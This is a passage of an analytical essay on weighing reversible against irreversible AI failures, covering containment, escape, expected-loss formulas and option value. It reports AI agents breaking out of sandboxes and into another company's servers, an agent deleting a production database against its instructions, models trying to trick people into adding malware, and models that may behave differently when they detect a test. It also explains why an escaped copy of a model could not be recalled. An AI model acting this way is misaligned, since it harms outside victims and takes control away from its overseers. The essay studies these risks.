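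A weakness of the method is that Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for both axes, because few of the scenarios contain enough detail to estimate persistence separately. They think this is acceptable for their 12 scenarios but not necessarily for others. The Jaguar Land Rover attack wasn't a loss of control over AI, but it shows the problem. At roughly $2.5 billion, it would score 64 on both axes, just past the line, even though the company had its factories running again in five weeks. An escaped model that lay hidden for a year without doing anything would be extremely persistent but score close to zero.

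Definitions of loss of control also differ on whether people must be unable to regain it. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a production database against its instructions, apparently the Replit case. This could count as loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It wouldn't count under the *International AI Safety Report*, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

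### Why nobody could recall an escaped copy

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four things that people often lump together as "rogue AI". Breaking in and breaking out have already happened, and OpenAI's agents did both in July. Sourbut calls the other two, full escape and infiltration by an AI acting as an insider, "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". He considers ordinary break-ins largely manageable, even though they cost trillions of dollars a year, because defenders keep finding and patching the weak points.

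A full escape usually means that a model is running on computers its developer doesn't control. In July, the models apparently kept running on OpenAI's computers while they acted on other people's, so OpenAI could stop them by shutting down the test. Shutting down the test would not have stopped a copy running somewhere else.

A trained model is a set of files containing numbers called *weights*. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Cruise could recall its software because it knew where its 950 vehicles were and could update them. The developer of an escaped model might not know where the copy was or how many others existed. The copy would not need the developer's passwords or updates, so cancelling them would not stop it. Even if the owners of the computers, perhaps in several countries, cooperated, nobody could be certain that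 every copy was gone. The developer of GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in its investigation, already can't take it back from people who have downloaded it.

Discussing people who misuse AI, former Meta executive Nick Clegg said there is no room with a "little fuse box" that would shut everything down, because the systems run on servers all over the world (The National, *Quest for ‘magic AI kill switch’ after US enemies take weapons systems offline*, 2026).

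A full escape could be short-lived. An escaped copy of one of the most capable models would need many expensive chips, and a data centre's operator might notice an unpaid bill or a sudden heavy load. But the developer would be relying on somebody else to notice.

### What the escapes so far support

The cases support the premise that containment can fail and hurt outsiders, and they show that the developer may be slow to find out. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what AI systems can do. This fits what happened in July, when Hugging Face shut the agents out before OpenAI knew they were its own.

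But an escape is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. The agent that got out of OpenAI's sandbox on 20 September apparently had no victim, while the agent that wiped PocketOS's data did so without breaking out of anything. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to trick real people into adding malware to an open-source project, according to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*. Scientific American reports that the models didn't break out of AISI's sandboxes, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. They also left behind accounts that later agents could reuse, which might have made the activity harder to end.

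A cybersecurity expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* objects that a containment failure doesn't show that an AI chose to escape. That seems right, but the containment argument doesn't depend on intent, because a model that gets out while trying to pass a test is just as uncontained as one that meant to escape.

A better objection is that, as far as anyone knows, no developer has yet lost the ability to shut its models down. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* raises the question of how much the incidents support the stronger claim that AI systems may become difficult to control. They support it somewhat, because agents have taken several of the steps that a full escape would need. They have found previously unknown flaws, reached the internet and run code on other companies'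 servers. None of the cases shows whether agents could also copy a large model out unnoticed and keep it running.

People who put containment first can accept all this and reply that they are ranking escapes by the worst that could follow, so waiting for a case of full escape would defeat the purpose. This is fair, but it moves the argument from what happened to how probable the worst outcome is, and the cases provide very little evidence about that.

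### Neither first, because the categories overlap

A third position is that it is a mistake to rank digital failures against physical ones, because either kind can lead to the other. Robots can be hacked as well as cause injuries. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects that robots will often run their models on board to avoid delays, which makes the models harder to protect than ones on a company's secure servers. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which researchers misled robots with text on posters and bags, so an attacker might not need access to the software.

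Robots can also leak data. The institute describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave it to the user, although it refuses to reveal such secrets in text. Such a leak would be an enterprise security compromise.

A digital action can also help to build a weapon. The National reports that a Yemen-based group used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, which it eventually test-fired, though there was no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. The group also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline, so Anthropic can refuse further requests but can't disable the toolkit.

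Digital actions can have lasting legal and financial effects too. Suppose an agent mistakenly signs a warehouse lease by email, and the landlord turns away another tenant. Deleting the email doesn't release the company from the lease. A payment sent to the wrong account may be recoverable on the same day but not a week later.

For legal intervention, the time available to act matters more than whether the harm is digital or physical. American courts can order someone to stop before a trial if waiting would cause irreparable harm, but this helps only while the harm is still to come. If an agent publishes a patient's diagnosis at noon, an order that evening can at most limit further copying. An order can come just as late after a physical mistake. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, and it asked a court for orders against OpenAI four months after the Hugging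 Face break-in, so these orders could protect only later victims.

Synnovis is the clearest example of the overlap, but the overlap doesn't make all failures equally bad. A company still has to divide its budget between guards on its robots and controls on its agents' passwords, and these are usually different people's jobs. A defender of the third position can answer that the company should compare the consequences it expects from each kind of failure and use the categories only to decide who does the work. That is probably the most useful version of the position, though it requires estimates the company may not have.

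### Accidents one at a time or all at once

Comparing failures one at a time leaves out how many happen together. Suppose 1,000 delivery robots each have a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring someone on any given day. On average, they injure one person a day. If the accidents are independent, the chance of ten or more injuries on the same day is about one in nine million. Now suppose the robots fail only together, because of a shared software fault that makes them each injure someone on one day in 1,000. The average is still one injury a day, but 1,000 injuries happen on the day the fault occurs.

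A city's hospitals can treat one extra patient a day, but if 1,000 arrived together, some would wait so long that a treatable injury became permanent. Failures that happen at the same time can be less reversible than the same failures spread out, even if the initial injuries are identical, because all the victims need the same help at once.

The same applies to data. Restoring PocketOS's database took about 30 minutes once the right people were in touch. If an agent had deleted 1,000 customers' databases and staff restored them one at a time, the work would take about 500 hours, or about three weeks without a break. In practice a hosting company would automate some of it, but the last customer would still wait much longer than the first.

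The evidence from hospital attacks is mixed. In the American ransomware study, patients could go to neighbouring hospitals, which would have been impossible if the attackers had shut those down too. Yet even when WannaCry hit many English hospitals at once, others kept running and could take patients.

A shared fault doesn't always cause simultaneous harm. Waymo's cars all received the software that mishandled school buses, but each one made the mistake only when it met a bus in certain circumstances. That spread the violations over weeks and gave people a chance to notice them before anyone was hurt. An attacker who controlled the fleet could make every car misbehave at once, and the connection that let Waymo correct more than 3,000 cars in twelve days could help an attacker gain that control. Alt and colleagues point out that a permanent network connection to a fleet is a security risk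 for this sort of reason, while shutting down robots without one may mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and homes.

Copies of one AI model are likely to share weaknesses too, though they don't all behave alike. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack in July. The risks from rival companies' models may not be independent either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) examines three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models and asks whether the leading laboratories have crossed the same capability threshold. If they have, switching to another supplier would protect a customer less than it seems.

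Companies often try to limit shared faults by giving an update to a few machines first, but this helps less with uncommon faults. Waymo's whole fleet had its first known school-bus violation about a week after the faulty release. At the same rate, a tenth of the fleet might have taken ten weeks to have one, and a trial group that small could have run for years without meeting the conditions that led to Cruise's crash.

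## How to weigh reversible and irreversible harm, with numbers

A company that has to divide its safety budget between robots and passwords can start by comparing the losses it expects from each. Reversibility already has a place in that sum:

Expected loss = probability × (interim harm + recovery cost + residual harm)

Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of losing its main database. With a good backup, it might recover every record at a cost of $30,000 in interrupted work and $10,000 in technicians' time. The expected loss is 1% of $40,000, or $400 a year. Without a backup, the interruption might cost $200,000 and the rebuilding $300,000, and the company might value the records it never recovers at $500,000. The expected loss is then $10,000 a year, so the backup is worth up to $9,600 a year.

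Multiplying the second figure because part of the loss is irreversible, as some assessors would, counts that part twice, since the $500,000 already covers it. A multiplier makes sense only if it stands for something missing from the sum, such as a future use for the old records that nobody has thought of yet. Even then, a separate estimate is better because other people can check it.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, use a related formula for AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and reach, and reduce severity by the chance that someone detects the harm in time and can repair it. If staff detect 90% of harmful actions in time and can repair 80% of those, they repair 72% of the harm and 28% remains.

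Their formula usefully includes detection, but it has no separate term for interim harm or the cost of recovery. A failure that people always repaired would count as no loss. Jaguar Land Rover's £1.9 billion stoppage would count as almost no loss, unless the assessor treated the lost weeks of production as unrepaired harm.

Either formula gives the wrong result if someone multiplies the separate averages of factors that rise and fall together. An attacker who takes over an agent makes harmful actions more likely, hides the evidence and reaches more systems at the same time. In a simulation of 500,000 invented episodes, Nagaraj and Lee got an expected loss of $838 per episode by multiplying the separate averages, but the true average was $1,775.

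### A fleet, a company and a laboratory

In another invented example, a robotaxi fleet causes an average of one permanent injury a year, a company has a 2% yearly chance of a data breach, and an AI laboratory has a 5% yearly chance of a sandbox escape.

| Event | Interim harm | Recovery cost | Residual harm | Total | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent injury | $0.6 million | $0.4 million | $4 million | $5 million | $5 million |
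| Data breach | $2 million | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $6 million | $120,000 |
| Usual sandbox escape | $2 million | $0.9 million | $0.1 million | $3 million | $150,000 |

The breach is the most expensive single event, but the fleet's expected loss is about 42 times the company's, mainly because the fleet has more exposure. If the fleet has 1,000 cars, each accounts for $5,000 of expected loss a year, and a fleet of 24 cars would have the same expected loss as the company. Whether robotaxis or data breaches are the bigger problem therefore depends on how many robotaxis there are.

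The usual escape isn't what people fear most, however. Let q be the chance that an escape becomes a disaster costing $10 billion, perhaps because the agent corrupts software that thousands of companies use. The laboratory's expected loss is then approximately:

0.05 × ($3 million + q × $10 billion)

| q | Yearly chance of the disaster | Laboratory's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $150,000 |
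| 0.01% | 1 in 200,000 | $200,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 | $650,000 |
| 0.97% | About 1 in 2,060 | $5 million |

At about 0.97%, the laboratory's expected loss equals the fleet's. This can happen even if the disaster is temporary, such as a stoppage about four times as costly as Jaguar Land Rover's, with every factory running normally a year later.

The laboratory won't soon have enough escapes to estimate q from experience. If q were 1%, there would still be about a 45% chance that 80 escapes caused no disaster. A value of 1% would look implausible only after roughly 300 harmless escapes, which would take this laboratory about 6,000 years. Escapes at other laboratories are informative only if they are similar, and the models keep changing. Any estimate of q therefore has to come mostly from reasoning about what an escaped agent could do.

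The average also leaves out the chance that a $10 billion disaster would bankrupt the laboratory before it compensated the victims. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein gives two reasons for special care with worst cases. The first is that people fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses. The second, which applies directly to q, is that a known probability is different from an unknown one.

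Adding more agents can reduce the risk per agent much less when they all use the same underlying model. In the simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a single agent needed a reserve of $2,245 to cover a one-in-100 bad outcome. The reserve per agent fell to $153 for 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when all 256 shared a model.

### Putting a price on an injury

Many people will object to the $5 million. Sunstein's second account of irreversibility holds that some losses are different in kind from money. If so, adding a spinal injury to a repair bill may look like a category mistake.

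One way to set such a price is to ask what people would pay to avoid a small risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of the injury, they would together pay $5 million to prevent one injury on average. This doesn't mean any of them would accept $5 million to be injured. The figure also depends on what people can afford, so a company that used local figures would protect rich neighbourhoods first.

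A defender of pricing can answer that people put a price on injuries through their decisions, even if they refuse to name a number. A company that rejects an $8 million sensor expected to prevent one injury has acted as if preventing that injury were worth less than $8 million. This argument seems right for anyone with a limited budget, but it doesn't show that $5 million is the correct figure.

The exact value placed on a permanent injury often doesn't change the ranking. With q at 0.1%, the fleet has the largest expected loss as long as that value is above $650,000, so someone who values a permanent injury at $2 million and someone who values it at $20 million would agree on the ranking. If q were 1%, the laboratory's expected loss would be $5.15 million, and the two would disagree.

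### When waiting is worth paying for

Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in another paper the same year, developed a theory of the lost options mentioned earlier by studying irreversible decisions. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the idea with a forest. Its owner can turn it into farmland now or later, but can't turn the farmland back into the same forest. If the owner may soon learn how valuable the forest is, keeping it for now has an extra advantage.

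The same reasoning applies to an AI system. In another invented example, a system earns 10 in each of two periods. It has a 10% chance of having a fault, which shows after one period of use, does damage and puts the system out of use. The company can start using the system now or spend the first period on a harmless test that always finds the fault if there is one.

| Plan | Result if sound (90%) | Result if faulty (10%) | Expected value |
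|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, with permanent damage of 150 | 20 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 4 |
| Test first, then start only if sound | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Start now, with damage repairable for 20 | 20 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 17 |

If the damage is permanent, testing first is better, because it is worth 9 and starting now is worth 4. If the company can repair the damage for 20, starting now is much better, because its value rises to 17 while testing first is still worth 9. But the result depends on the size of the loss, not on whether the damage can be repaired. Testing first is better whenever the loss is more than 100, so a repair bill of 150 would justify the test as much as a permanent loss of 150.

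The advantage of 5 comes from comparing the two plans, so adding it to the 150 as a premium for irreversibility would count it twice. The OECD chapter makes a similar point about forests, where option value is not a separate component of total value, though the literature often presents it as one.

Economists measure this advantage in two ways. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, treats it as the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open:

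Option value = E[max(start, don't start)] − max(E[start], E[don't start])

E means the probability-weighted average. The first term is the average result if the company learns about the fault before choosing, and the second is the best average result it can get without learning. For a choice made at the beginning of the second period, the first term is 9. The second is 0, because starting without knowing would yield −5 on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 140) and the company would do better not to start. This measure therefore gives an option value of 9. The OECD chapter instead compares waiting with the best immediate choice, which gives the 5. Neither measure assumes that the company dislikes risk.

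Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, have replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages. In the example, an analyst who did this would consider only the −5, conclude that waiting was worth nothing, and start at once.

That conclusion would be correct if the test taught the company nothing, because the only benefit of waiting is what the company learns. Testing first is better than starting now only if the test catches at least about 64% of faults. This is a difficulty with AI because, as Nagaraj and Lee note, a system that detects a test may behave differently during it.

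Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption doesn't fit driverless cars well. Cruise could have kept its cars off the road for two years without learning what they would do with a pedestrian underneath. When faults appear only in use, it is better to start small than to delay. If the company ran its system at a tenth of full scale for the first period, it would earn 1 and risk damage of 15. If this revealed the fault as reliably as full use, the plan would be worth 8.5, almost as much as the harmless test. But a small trial may reveal nothing if the fault is rare.

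Tests can also do damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Any decision to run a test therefore has to account for the harm the agents could do outside it.

It is hard to say how large option values usually are. The OECD chapter found few estimates, mostly about the environment. In a study of Costa Rican forests, uncertainty justified more conservation, but the option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

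### Can review and recovery replace prevention?

In the database example, a backup was worth buying because it made recovery cheap. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no amount of review or recovery can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. In their model, *review* means checking an agent's actions and blocking the harmful ones, and *recovery* means rolling actions back and limiting how far their effects spread. *Prevention* makes an action impossible, for example by never giving the agent permission to take it.

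They measure tail risk by *expected shortfall*, which here is the average loss in the worst 1% of episodes. In their example, the company wants to keep this below $2,500. Irreversible catastrophes happen in about 0.59% of episodes and cost at least $50,000 each. They therefore make up 59% of the worst 1%, so even if every other loss were zero, the average would be at least:

(0.0059 / 0.01) × $50,000 = $29,500

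This is almost 12 times the limit. Their simulated catastrophes usually cost more than $50,000, which raises the average to $147,979. Perfect recovery from all other losses wouldn't help. The cheapest solution they find prevents about 99% of the catastrophes, even though they assume that a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

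The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and call the result a claim about how a particular system's controls are arranged, "not a universal law". If review blocks some share of the catastrophes, the minimum loss falls by the same share. Review would have to block about 98% of them to reduce the minimum loss from $147,979 to $2,500.

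In another simulation in the same paper, review blocks 90% of the harmful actions it examines, including irreversible ones, but it can't examine everything. Review helps a great deal but isn't enough, because about 0.066% of sessions still end in a catastrophe, or 660 catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year.

The assumption fits the Cruise accident, in which the car moved off with the woman underneath before a remote assistant could intervene, but it doesn't fit the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's staff had seen warnings weeks earlier. The theorem also treats the set of irreversible actions as given, but a company can sometimes change it, as PocketOS's hosting company did by adding a delay before deletions take effect.

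Review and prevention also overlap. One preventive measure Nagaraj and Lee suggest is to send irreversible actions down a separate path with its own authorisation. If a person gives that authorisation, this is hard to distinguish from review. In practice, the important thing is that the check happens before the action takes effect.

Prevention suits software better than vehicles. A company can usually deny an agent permission to delete backups and lose almost nothing, but a robotaxi has to move to be useful, and any moving car could hit someone. Preventive measures for a robotaxi, such as a lower speed near schools, can therefore only reduce the risk. Preventive barriers can also fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did.

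### When precaution does the permanent damage

Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. The test in the two-period example is such an option, and it requires giving up the 10 that the system would have earned.

But Sunstein also objects to precautionary rules that consider only one side of a decision, because precaution can itself cause irreversible losses. Suppose a regulator keeps the hypothetical robotaxi fleet off the road for a year of further tests, which prevents one permanent injury. If human drivers covering the same miles would permanently injure three people, the delay causes two more permanent injuries than it prevents. The difference would be about ten if Waymo's claim of 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers also held for permanent injuries.

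In the two-period example, testing first was better by 5, so starting now would be the better plan if the delay itself caused a permanent loss of more than 5. The OECD chapter describes a similar conflict in climate policy, where money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable and the climate damage from not spending it may be irreversible.

One reply is that the risks on the two sides are often far from equal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* accepts that replacing offshore oil drilling with nuclear power would mean risks on both sides, but argues that saving energy would avoid many of the wells with no appreciable risk. The group does advocacy, but the point is fair and applies to many software precautions. For example, keeping a backup out of an agent's reach hardly endangers anyone. The group's claim that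 cost-benefit analysis assumes technology can reverse all harms is less convincing, because an analyst can include residual harm, as the formula above does. Its complaint that analysts often lack the data they need is more serious, as the trouble with q shows.

Lifting a robotaxi ban would not undo any injuries it had caused, even though supporters of precaution can point out that a regulator can let the cars back on the road next year. These injuries are easy to overlook because nobody reports an ordinary crash as the result of a robotaxi ban. To answer Sunstein's objection, a regulator therefore has to estimate the injuries with and without the ban, even if one estimate is rough.

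### Four rules for deciding

A company could use any of four rules to turn such estimates into decisions. The table applies them to the fleet, the company and the laboratory, with q set at 0.1%.

| Rule | Result in the invented example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The fleet comes first at $5 million, then the laboratory at $650,000 and the company at $120,000 | The probability is a guess, or one loss could ruin the organisation |
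| Added weights | Doubling residual harm raises the fleet's figure to $9 million and leaves the order unchanged | Nobody can say what the weight stands for |
| Fixed limits on irreversible harm | A ban on causing permanent injuries stops the fleet, while a limit of one disaster in 10,000 years allows the laboratory | Every option breaks the limit, or the limit ignores how often people use the system |
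| Separate scores | The fleet is worst for injuries, the company for stolen data and the laboratory for possible disasters | One option is better on one score and worse on another |

Expected loss works best for frequent failures with good records, such as minor collisions. It is weakest for the laboratory case, where a small change in a guess can reverse the ranking.

Giving irreversible harm extra weight can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a company can afford only one of two precautions. One would prevent a permanent loss of $1 million, and the other would prevent a stoppage that costs $1.5 million but does no lasting damage. If the company counts permanent losses double, it chooses the first and ends up $500,000 worse off. Extra weight is defensible if it corrects for something the estimates are known to omit, such as lost options, and is removed once the estimates include it.

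Fixed limits rule out some harms whatever the benefit. Nagaraj and Lee point out that someone with enough to gain will accept even a very large penalty. This is a good reason to forbid an agent outright from actions such as wiping a hospital's backups, when the ban has few drawbacks. But a limit of zero on permanent injuries would stop all driving and most surgery. It also gives no guidance when both options break it, as robotaxis and human drivers do.

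Limits above zero can also mislead, because they can sound stricter than they are. A limit of one catastrophe in 1,000 sessions allows 1,000 catastrophes a year if there are a million sessions a year. This limit made no difference in the solution that Nagaraj and Lee calculate, because it required preventing only about 90% of the catastrophes, while their limit on the worst 1% of losses already required preventing about 99%.

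Injuries, leaked data and money can be scored separately, without averaging the scores. Nagaraj and Lee favour this approach because they see no defensible exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a broken rule, and they think setting one hides a value judgement in a constant. They would have the finance department set the limit for money, the privacy office set the limit for data, and a risk committee or the board decide trade-offs between the two.

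A board can use this to reject a plan that is worse than another on every score, but not to choose between safer sensors for its robots and a stronger sandbox for its agents when it can afford only one. The directors then have to weigh injuries against the chance of a disaster themselves, perhaps less consistently than if they had written down a rate for trading one against the other. If they choose the sensors, they should at least record what chance of a disaster they accepted in exchange, so next year's board can check whether it still agrees.
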